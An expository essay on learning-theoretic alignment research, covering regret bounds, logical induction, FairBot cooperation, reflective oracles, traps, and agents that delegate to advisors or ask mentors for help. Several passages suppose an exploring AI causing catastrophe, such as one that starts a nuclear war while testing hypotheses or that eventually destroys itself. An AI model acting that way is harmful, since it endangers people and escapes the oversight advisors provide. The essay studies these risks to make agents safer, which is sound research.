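The guarantee also lacks a rate of convergence, and no computable rate is possible. Suppose we could compute how long to wait until the price of any given sentence is within 1/4 of its limit. The limit is 1 for sentences that the theorem prover will prove and 0 for those it will refute. We could then run the market for that long and check whether the price is above 1/2. This would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no algorithm can do.

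Kosoy objected to this line of work in a 2019 online discussion with Abram Demski, who studies the theory of idealized agents. She thought natural models show how prediction helps an agent obtain reward, but she was not convinced that logic has a meaningful connection to obtaining it. An agent might use logic to reason about programs that take too long to run, but she doubted this would lead to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic couldn't provide. She saw some value in logical induction, but did not think the logic was the important part. She was also unsure how much the related forecasting methods matter, because maximizing the worst-case reward is more natural in reinforcement learning.

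### Kosoy and Demski on the right notion of regret

The same discussion turned into an argument about method. Kosoy said that Demski thinks about what happens inside an algorithm, while she thinks about which desiderata the algorithm satisfies. She trusts her approach more because people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but they should be able to explain what they mean by "intelligent agent". Her usual desideratum is a regret bound, which refers only to expected utility. Such a bound doesn't rule out agents that build models, and the algorithms in her proofs use posterior sampling, which needs a model of the environment.

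Demski answered that he thought about desiderata too. He suspected that Kosoy already knew which kind of regret she wanted to minimize and was looking for algorithms to do it. He was less sure which kind was relevant, and was looking for a formulation that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy replied that she did both, and agreed that theorists have to keep refining the regret criterion to capture subtler kinds of optimality.

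Demski wanted to capture, among other things, the benefit of thinking before acting. A system might work out the rules of chess from indirect information without ever playing. After that, it is limited by thinking time rather than by a lack of games to learn from. Kosoy agreed that computation is sometimes the bottleneck, but insisted that the agent needs a training sequence at some point, or it could never learn the rules.

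Kosoy then sketched an agent that could reason in advance. It has access to a computer that will run any program for a limited time, and its hypotheses can describe parts of the world in terms of programs. Suppose some part of the world behaves like a short program that runs slowly, and a much longer program gives the same answers quickly. The agent can learn the short program from few observations because it is a simple hypothesis, but each answer arrives too late to be useful. Learning the longer program from observations would take enormous amounts of data. The agent can instead compare the two programs in its free time, find that they agree, and use the fast one when it has to act. Kosoy considered the idea unfinished, but it shows how a theory of learning could cover a benefit that Demski had attributed to logic.

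Demski defended logical induction without appealing to reward. It had greatly improved his understanding of how mathematicians make conjectures, and he thought a result could tell us something about intelligence without improving a regret bound for any reward learner. It had also led him to think about partial models, which describe only some of the regularities in an environment, after years of thinking about Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe everything. Kosoy conceded that logical induction had also influenced her to move away from Bayesian purism and towards these incomplete models.

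That concession counts against using the four questions to decide what people should work on. Logical induction gives no bound on reward and no rate of convergence, yet it helped move the regret criterion's main advocate towards the kind of hypothesis that infra-Bayesianism uses. She might have adopted it anyway, and one researcher's recollection is thin evidence about how theories develop. But logical induction would have failed the test, and that result would have given no sign of what the work would lead to.

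### Cooperation by proof

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs that can read each other's source code can avoid mutual defection. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

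Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let X be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If X has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so X is true. The proof system can derive this conditional, "if X is provable, then X", from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves such a sentence also proves X itself, so both copies find a proof of X and cooperate. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs that search only through proofs of limited length.

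The result does guarantee a reward in a single game against a defined set of opponents. But FairBot is given the payoffs and the opponent's code from the start, so it has nothing to learn and a learning rate doesn't apply. Kosoy considers the approach of having agents prove theorems about each other poorly motivated. She would instead study a population of learners that meet in pairs for single games and see each other's code, so that they could learn to reason about code.

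She also proposed a game without proofs. Both programs run side by side with access to each other's code, and each must always have an answer ready. After each step, the run has a fixed chance of ending, and the programs' current answers then become their moves. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy whatever answer the simulation produces. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of ending the run and copying takes three steps. Against a program that always defects, the copier will still be cooperating when the run ends only about 3% of the time. If the payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the defector's expected payoff is about 1.06, while another copier would get 2. If the chance of ending is low enough, two copiers are in equilibrium, like two tit-for-tat players in a repeated game.

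Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the source code altogether. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent playing against its exact copy can infer that the copy will cooperate if it does, and so has a reason to cooperate. These agents do learn, and converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. That is a weaker claim than a regret bound, which compares the agent with the best it could have done in the true environment.

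### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

The convergence result of Meulemans and colleagues assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true environment, including the other learning agents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the same condition in 1993. They proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game each give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, they come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Having agents simulate each other doesn't solve it, because Alice would simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on forever.

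Small classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, take every strategy that cooperates until some fixed round or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response of the same type. Any Nash equilibrium of a known game is an even simpler solution, with one strategy per player. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give both examples and call the equilibrium solution trivial because it doesn't necessarily involve any learning.

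Their own class contains every computable strategy. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. For example, a program could use the oracle to check which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives either answer with equal probability, which makes both outputs equally likely and the answer consistent. Players who share an oracle can therefore reason about each other without an infinite regress.

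Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results with this device. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, if players use Thompson sampling, the probability that their strategies are within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. The second result holds for every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist. The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce successive approximations that converge to them, but no one can tell how close the latest approximation is.

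This theorem comes closer to a regret bound than any other result about idealized reasoners discussed so far, because the players learn and the theorem concerns the reward they obtain. However, it gives no rate, and it compares a player at each point with the best that the player could still do from there. Losses in earlier rounds don't count, even if they are permanent. Leike and Hutter criticized a related criterion on these grounds, since an agent can meet it by entering a trap where the best remaining policy is simple and earns very little reward.

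The shared oracle is the other weak point. Many reflective oracles exist, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that having every agent use the same one amounts to centrally coordinating their designs. Wyeth and colleagues agree that the assumption is critical and hard to justify. They suggest that it might hold for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

The oracle's influence shows in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. A Bayesian player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that tiny random changes to the payoffs make such ties almost impossible, so rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that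 the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the expected rewards are exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but the tie that makes the players randomize then comes from the oracle and not from anything they have observed.

Wyeth and colleagues describe their work as a solution to the full problem and say that a 2016 version did not completely prove it. Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem open despite the progress with reflective oracles. They want a general and natural class that contains its own low-regret learner, so a convergence result alone would not be enough. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies reflective oracles to prediction and cites Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting with incomplete models, but a guarantee about prediction alone would not cover reward.

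| Result | Must the agent learn? | Does it bound reward? | Does it give a rate? | Could a computer run the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Only on average over its own prior | Only for predictions along its own path | No |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | No | No | No | Not specified |
| Logical induction | Yes, about mathematics | No | No | Yes, but far too slowly |
| Cooperation by proof | No | Yes, in a single game | Not applicable | Yes, with limited proof length |
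| Reflective oracles in unknown games | Yes | Yes, from the current round onwards | No | Only in the limit |
| Efficient learner for robust bandits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bounds that pass too easily

Kosoy's trivially learnable class is easy to spot and reject because it contains only one environment. A larger class can be just as trivial to learn. For example, a class could contain a million two-armed bandits with different payoffs, where the left arm is always better. A program that always plays left has zero regret in all of them, runs instantly and doesn't need its observations. Anyone who checked only that the class was large would answer yes to all four questions about the program's regret bound.

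One remedy is to compare each bound with the best that an agent could do while ignoring everything it observes. In the million bandits, such an agent already has zero regret, so the bound adds nothing. In the earlier example, where two options give a reward with probability 0.6 and 0.4 in unknown order, the best such agent picks at random. It loses 0.1 per round on average, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The optimistic algorithm's bound of about 280 shows that it learns something in that time, but the bound of about 4,300 for posterior sampling is too loose to show this, although posterior sampling may well do better in practice than its bound.

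The gap between the performance a bound guarantees and the best that an agent can achieve while ignoring its observations shows how much of that performance must come from experience. It doesn't show whether the class of environments is worth learning, because a bound can exceed what any such agent achieves and still cover only bandits.

### Results that fail and still matter

The opposite error is to dismiss a result because it doesn't bound regret. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they approximately agree about a set of tasks. He starts from Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree, but he doesn't assume a shared prior. For each task in turn, his agents exchange messages until they reach a common prior, then continue until they agree.

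If there are many tasks or many agents, no procedure can always bring the agents into agreement efficiently, even if they have unlimited computing power. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible states of a task. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and each further feature doubles that number. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, the number of steps grows exponentially in the number of states. In one version, where the agents must be indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians, Nayebi calculates that the number of steps can exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

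None of this bounds a learner's reward. But like Kosoy's argument about human values, it addresses whether an AI can get the information it needs in time. It could be called a sample-complexity result if messages count as a kind of data, though anyone who insists on a bound on reward would have to discard it.

Whether the result matters for alignment depends on how much agreement alignment requires. Nayebi notes that not every task needs close agreement to avoid a catastrophe, and contrasts making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant. Two agents can also agree on a bad plan. His lower bounds apply to the general case, so they may not hold when people and AI systems start with similar priors or work on a small set of tasks. He recommends aiming for both, for instance by training AI systems on human preferences early.

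Nayebi's reason for studying ideal agents also shows why the question about computers should apply only to positive results. If a procedure is too slow for cooperative agents with unlimited computing power, it won't become faster when the agents are limited, faulty or hostile. An impossibility result for idealized reasoners therefore carries over to real ones, provided the real ones have no option that the idealized ones lacked. A guarantee of good performance may not carry over, because it may depend on calculations that no real agent can do. The theorem on bad priors, another negative result, guarantees nothing about any learner's reward, but it is among the best reasons to ask for such guarantees.

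With these two changes, the test can compare finished theorems fairly well. It cannot settle Demski's question of which notion of regret is right, because it takes the notion as given. It also cannot determine how broad the class of environments should be. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the priors for which near-optimal behaviour is known to be feasible are too poor to describe the real world in any detail and usually have no preference for simple hypotheses. AIXI's class is rich enough to describe almost anything, but it includes environments with irreversible mistakes, and no agent has a regret bound that holds across the whole class.

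## Irreversible mistakes and the environments no agent can learn

In the 2018 discussion of her agenda, Kosoy gave an example of a problem that no learner can solve. An agent faces two buttons. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 in every round forever, and the other leads to hell, where it is 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart without pressing one, and it goes to hell if it hasn't chosen within a minute.

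Let X be the environment in which A leads to heaven, and Y the one in which B does. Everything the agent sees before it chooses is the same in both, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. When γ is close to 1, the minute of waiting carries almost no weight, and the regret is about

1 − p in X, and at least p in Y.

These add up to at least 1, so the regret is 1/2 or more in at least one of the environments, however close γ is to 1. Tossing a coin gives a regret of 1/2 in both, which is the best guarantee available. More experience can't help, because the agent's first informative observation comes after its only decision.

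A class that contains X and Y is unlearnable no matter what else it contains, since a learner needs low regret in every member. The class of all computable environments contains both, because a few lines of code can simulate either one. Unlimited computing power would not make this class learnable. A regret bound therefore requires leaving out X or Y, and probably both, since there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

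In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes how theorists usually avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or ignore losses that earlier episodes have made unavoidable. If such losses don't count, an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for broad classes of environments under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

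Kosoy defines a trap as an action that lowers the best value the agent can still achieve in the limit as γ approaches 1. A terrible outcome that no action could prevent is therefore not a trap. When a commenter objected that the second law of thermodynamics makes everything irreversible, Kosoy replied that the heat death of the universe is not a trap because no one could have avoided it. For a fixed γ, the concept is less precise, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value.

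Whether there is a trap, and therefore what regret bound is possible, also depends on whether the theorist treats the uncertainty as the agent's ignorance or as chance in the world. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven. There is now one environment instead of two, and even an agent that knows it perfectly can expect only 1/2. Pressing either button therefore has zero regret, although the agent is as likely to end up in hell as before.

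### Why planning with traps is hard

An agent that can't have low regret in both environments could still press the button that is more likely to lead to heaven. This is the Bayes-optimal choice, which is easy to find here but not in general. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the NP-hardness result without a derivation, but a small construction shows where the difficulty comes from.

An agent must set each switch in a row to up or down, one after another and only once. There is a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is up, or switch 4 is down, or switch 7 is up". Exactly one condition matters, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one that does. It goes to heaven as soon as it sets a switch that meets this condition, and to hell if it sets the last switch without meeting it. Until then it learns only that it isn't in heaven yet, so its plan amounts to a fixed list of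 switch positions. The plan's value is roughly the share of conditions that those positions satisfy.

Finding the best positions is a standard NP-hard problem called maximum 3-satisfiability. Approximating it is also hard. Johan Håstad proved that even when some choice of positions satisfies every condition, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the conditions, the share that random positions satisfy on average.

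Each hypothesis in this construction is deterministic and has only a few more states than there are switches. There is one hypothesis per condition, so the number of hypotheses is small relative to the size of the problem but grows with it. With only five deterministic hypotheses, planning would be easy, because the agent would only have to track its state and which hypotheses were still possible, and five hypotheses have only 32 subsets.

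The difficulty arises because hell is permanent. If the agent returned to the start after a failure, it could set all the switches to up and then all of them to down, and one of these attempts would satisfy whichever condition mattered.

An NP-hardness result doesn't rule out algorithms that guarantee some fraction of the best value, as random settings do here. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for such algorithms. It also asks whether Bayes-optimal planning might be PSPACE-hard, which would probably put it beyond NP and make good approximations less likely. Another proposal is an agent that runs programs to learn about computation before it acts. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent can learn from its mistakes there and use what it learns to plan in a world where mistakes are permanent.

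### Slow learning without traps

Excluding traps can make a class of environments learnable, but learning may still take unreasonably long. In the password example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent types bits into a terminal. If the complete string is correct, the agent reaches a state with a reward of 1 per step and can stay there. If it is wrong, the agent starts again from an empty string. All other states give no reward.

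There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, 20-bit passwords. An agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average. At 20 steps each, this takes about 10.5 million steps, during which the agent earns nothing, while an agent that knew the password would need 20 steps. Yet some fixed rules and 20 bits are enough to describe the environment, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. With a 40-bit password, the average search takes 22 trillion steps.

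Kosoy had hoped for a regret bound that depends on how much an agent has to learn. It would grow no faster than a power of the environment's description length, times a power of the longest travel time between states, times T raised to an exponent below 1. The password example rules this out. Over the first T = 2^N steps, an agent facing an N-bit password has only a 1 in N chance of finding it, so its regret is close to T. If the bound contains a factor of √T, the other factors must multiply to about 2^(N/2), which is about a million for 40 bits and grows faster than any fixed power of N.

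For each password length, the average regret still goes to zero, so the example meets the definition of learnability. However, the regret falls too slowly for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

Kosoy suggests treating the password as chance and not as something the agent should have learned, because only brute force could find it. She wants to separate structure from chance using *sophistication*, a measure of how much of a description is structure and how much is random detail. Treating something as chance can hide a danger. In the two-button example, once a coin inside the environment decides which button is good, the regret disappears even though the danger remains. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the same point more generally, noting that if the theorist merges the whole prior into a single environment, the Bayes-optimal agent has no regret. Separating structure from chance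 is therefore useful only if it doesn't define away the things an agent ought to learn.

### Can the demand apply to a civilization?

Kosoy used the two-button example to ask a commenter what assumption would exclude at least one of the environments. The commenter didn't want to exclude either, and thought theorists should instead give up *asymptotic optimality*, the demand that an agent's performance approach the best possible in every environment of a class. The agent would maximize expected utility under a good prior. The commenter thought asymptotic optimality could apply to bounded optimization problems but not to steering a civilization.

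Kosoy looked for an assumption that would fit our world. She suggested that humanity may have avoided traps mainly because its environment is favourable. A single person or small group would find it hard to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on trying something very unusual. Billions of years of evolution have also produced no gene sequence that destroyed all life. She also thought that some optimism is part of rationality. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

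The commenter answered that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of people die would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. Avoiding nuclear war takes constant thought, and trial and error would not be enough. The evidence from survival is also biased, because anyone who looks back on a planet's history lives on a planet where life survived. The record would look favourable even if life had died out on most similar planets.

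Kosoy then proposed that agents explore the world in layers. Evolution came first, then humanity as a whole, then individuals and small groups, perhaps followed by AI. Each learner is more powerful than its predecessor and inherits what its predecessor learned. Kosoy assumed that the first learner falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ and runs for a time T₀ short enough that ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1. For example, a learner with a risk of one in a million per year could explore for 10,000 years with a total risk of about 1%. The first learner's observations then allow the next learner to proceed at a similarly low risk, and so on.

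The commenter objected that people can't fully explore the current layer, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite, since people already know enough from earlier layers to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. She wanted to describe the environments in which an agent reliably learns about a trap before reaching it. She added that posterior sampling doesn't require trying actions already known to be bad.

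But an agent that uses posterior sampling does try actions that it considers only probably bad. The commenter imagined an AI that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. This AI would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each learning period, and a 64% chance of starting one within 20 periods if its beliefs didn't change. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis before starting a war, since the agent's initial peaceful policy would lose value faster under that hypothesis than under the alternative. To formalize this, she suggested a prior in which an environment's weight falls exponentially with the regret the agent would have there.

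The commenter called this a hack because an agent with such a prior would assume that the world is magically good to it, when it should rely on specific facts about how the world works. The commenter's examples were that physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, that most effects of an action dissipate, and that small systems often resemble large ones, so people can use them as models. Kosoy found the list reasonable and thought several items amounted to saying that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as long as no one pushes it too hard.

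They didn't settle the question. Kosoy admitted that the layered assumption applies to the prior as a whole, not to any particular environment, and that it may amount to little more than assuming the prior is learnable. The commenter found the research worthwhile but did not expect our world to belong to the class of environments it covers, and wouldn't trust an algorithm that was safe only within that class.

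This objection is hard to answer from within learning theory. If our world has traps that the assumption excludes, the regret bound doesn't apply, and the agent's willingness to explore becomes dangerous. But the commenter's alternative also needs an assumption, because a Bayesian agent avoids only the traps its prior makes it expect.

### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about agents that can't rule out any computable environment. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected value from its current position converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from that position. This requirement is weak because, as in the theorem about reflective oracles, past losses don't count.

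Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever. They show that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then either cause it or lose access to it, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some plan of fixed length has at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls incapacitated, meaning too limited to destroy itself.

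The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it tried a plan only ten times, although it kept getting the opportunity. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent tries the plan an eleventh time, and then gives maximal reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out. The agent has to try the plan again to be asymptotically optimal there, and the same argument applies after any finite number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts.

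A slightly weaker version of the result applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that it holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known when they wrote, even without the assumption about near-maximal reward.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In a simplified example from the same paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 per round. Another action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to it always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action in the first round and switching to the safe one if the reward is 0 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action still gives 0 in round 100, the probability that it always will rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. A Bayes-optimal agent then never tries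 it again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

The theorem supports the commenter's doubts but doesn't refute Kosoy, who had already rejected guarantees for all computable environments. In the 2018 discussion, she insisted that optimality should hold as γ approaches 1, not merely after enough time has passed, because an agent that only becomes optimal eventually may lose most of its utility first. The theorem does rule out the idea that a weaker guarantee could make the class of all computable environments manageable.

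### Asking an advisor

An agent that can't safely find out which button is good could ask someone who knows. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy gives the agent an extra action that lets an advisor act in its place. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what happened.

The theorem assumes that the agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor never takes an action that loses long-term value, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane.

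The algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling that samples a new hypothesis at the start of each interval. The agent discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. An action that passes this test is safe under all of those hypotheses, because a sane advisor never enters a trap.

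In the two-button example, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose it draws environment X and plans to press A. A sane advisor would never press A in Y, so the agent delegates. The advisor presses A, which rules out Y, and the agent goes to heaven. X and Y are learnable together because the advisor's choice reveals which environment the agent is in, which the agent could not have found out safely by itself.

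In each of the N environments, the regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). When the effective lifespan grows 10,000-fold, the regret bound shrinks to a tenth and the number of delegations increases only tenfold.

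The agent can also do much better than its advisor. In a bandit no action is a trap, so even an advisor who picks at random is sane, and an agent that always delegated to that advisor would never improve. But the bound is loose. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and C = 1, it drops below the worst possible regret only when the effective lifespan exceeds about 55 million rounds. The agent must also know γ in advance.

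Cohen and colleagues designed an idealized agent, Mentee, that can face any computable environment and leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred in about 7% of its steps and did better on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. But the theory gives no rate of convergence, and it makes only the exploration safe, so Mentee could still destroy itself by generalizing badly when it acts on its own.

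### The expanding safety envelope

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers an agent that explores without an advisor but knows at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. Taking these actions may reveal more safe actions, and so on. A robot on a frozen lake could start on ice it knows to be thick, measure the ice next to it, and move there if that ice is also thick enough. The benchmark for the agent's long-run performance would then be the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered to be safe.

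This changes the benchmark more than it changes the agent. If the panel has a third button that always pays 0.5 and is known to be safe, the agent cannot safely find out which of the other buttons leads to heaven. The best discoverable policy is therefore to press the safe button forever. An agent that does so has no regret by this measure but gets only half the reward it could have had. Another limitation, which Kosoy notes, is that an agent with a rich prior can establish only approximately that an action is safe.

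### Counting the total risk

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a finite list of environments. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a set of measurements, and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is its probability of surviving all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

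This total has to go to zero, because even a low average risk adds up over many rounds. An agent with a 0.1% risk per round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The agent also has to become more independent over time, with the share of rounds in which it asks for help going to zero.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that if the agent takes the action the mentor chose for a similar input, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. This isn't enough in general. They prove that, in the worst case, the regret of any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds approaches 1.

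The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 20,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 95% of the sections. A wrong guess has on average about a 1 in 80,000 chance of causing disaster, but the agent makes around 475,000 of them. Its chance of survival is therefore about 0.3%, while the mentor is certain to survive.

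The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor what to do at random times. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the other questions limit the loss from each mistake. When each input has n numbers, the regret over T steps falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

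With one number per input and a million rounds, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten numbers they come to about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent would still ask in almost three quarters of the rounds. A realistic description of a road or a patient contains far more than ten numbers. The theorem also compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so the comparison leaves out any losses from the agent steering itself into more dangerous situations. Plaut and colleagues ended by posing the harder problem of an agent that has to plan ahead, can make irreversible mistakes, and gets only one attempt.

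### Where the advisor's knowledge comes from

A sane advisor is assumed to help the agent avoid traps that it could not learn to avoid alone. Kosoy conceded in 2018 that this assumption might only hide the difficulty elsewhere. Children explore while their parents keep them away from traps, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but humanity had no parent. Evolution supplied some knowledge in advance, and she accepted that this regress has to end somewhere. The advisor therefore doesn't explain why anyone can avoid traps in an unknown world.

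These results answer a narrower question about how an AI can take over knowledge that people already have. A surgeon or a pilot avoids most fatal mistakes without being able to write down how. The theorems show that a learner can acquire this ability from a limited number of demonstrations, and Kosoy's theorem shows that it can then surpass the person who gave them.

Its weak point is the word "never". Suppose the advisor is a driver who is otherwise careful but runs a red light once, and nothing happens. A sane advisor would not have done this if running red lights were a trap, so Kosoy's agent discards every hypothesis in which it is one and may go on to run red lights regularly. In 2018 Kosoy planned a version in which the advisor has a small but non-zero error rate. Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor, but their guarantee is only as strong as the mentor's performance. If the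 mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same has almost no regret. They suggest that it may be better not to use the AI at all where no reliably safe mentor exists.

In 2018, a commenter raised a more difficult case. An advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so in a world the AI has already changed. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, handing control to the advisor doesn't help. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary explaining the reasons for each step, and that the AI do the same. The advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation, so neither would the AI. The commenter replied that this amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed but thought transparency would follow from the learning set-up and wouldn't have to be added separately.

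Kosoy had not proved this, and the advisor would still have to judge whether the explanation is right. For driving or surgery, many people have the necessary judgement, and others can check their records. For a decision that could end a civilization, no one has a record of making it safely. Kosoy acknowledged that where testing is impossible, the AI has to fall back on human judgement.

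## Regret when the true environment is outside the hypothesis class

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's hypothesis class contains the true environment, which is close to impossible for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the world as a Markov process would have an astronomical number of states. The world also carries out far more computation than any agent inside it could reproduce.

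### Worlds that contain the learner

The difficulty is greatest when the environment includes the agent itself or others like it. If a program had a fast and exact model of itself, it could use the model to predict its next action and then do something else, which is a contradiction. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the underlying limit *irreflexivity*: an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. This limit matters for an AI that models the hardware it runs on, rewrites its own code or deals with other AI systems. It also underlies the grain-of-truth problem, which Wyeth and colleagues address with reflective oracles.

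Gelb illustrates the danger with a betting game. In each round a predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-no questions, and Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. He can decline to bet, or bet on the answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. Omega can predict both the correct answers and Bob's bets, so it chooses a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. He keeps betting as long as all his hypotheses treat the questions and answers as independent of how he bets. A cruder learner that only compared its average winnings from betting and declining would soon stop betting.

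Pathak, who later wrote the robust-bandits paper with Kosoy, doubted in the discussion of Gelb's post that irreflexivity is always an obstacle to learning. His counterexample is a class of two hypotheses, each of which assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both numbers are NP-hard to calculate, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if the learner can choose which network to ask about, it can tell the hypotheses apart with one question. For a network of ten points that are all connected to each other, the first hypothesis gives 10 and the second gives 1. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class, not of its individual members.

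A reply accepted the example but considered it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. People also have to specify the class without already knowing nearly everything about the universe, so it has to be broad and mostly uninformative. The reply called it extremely implausible that such a class could be feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the real universe. Even after Pathak's learner finds out which rule is true, it can't calculate the number for a large, irregular network, so an agent rewarded for predicting those numbers would still do badly.

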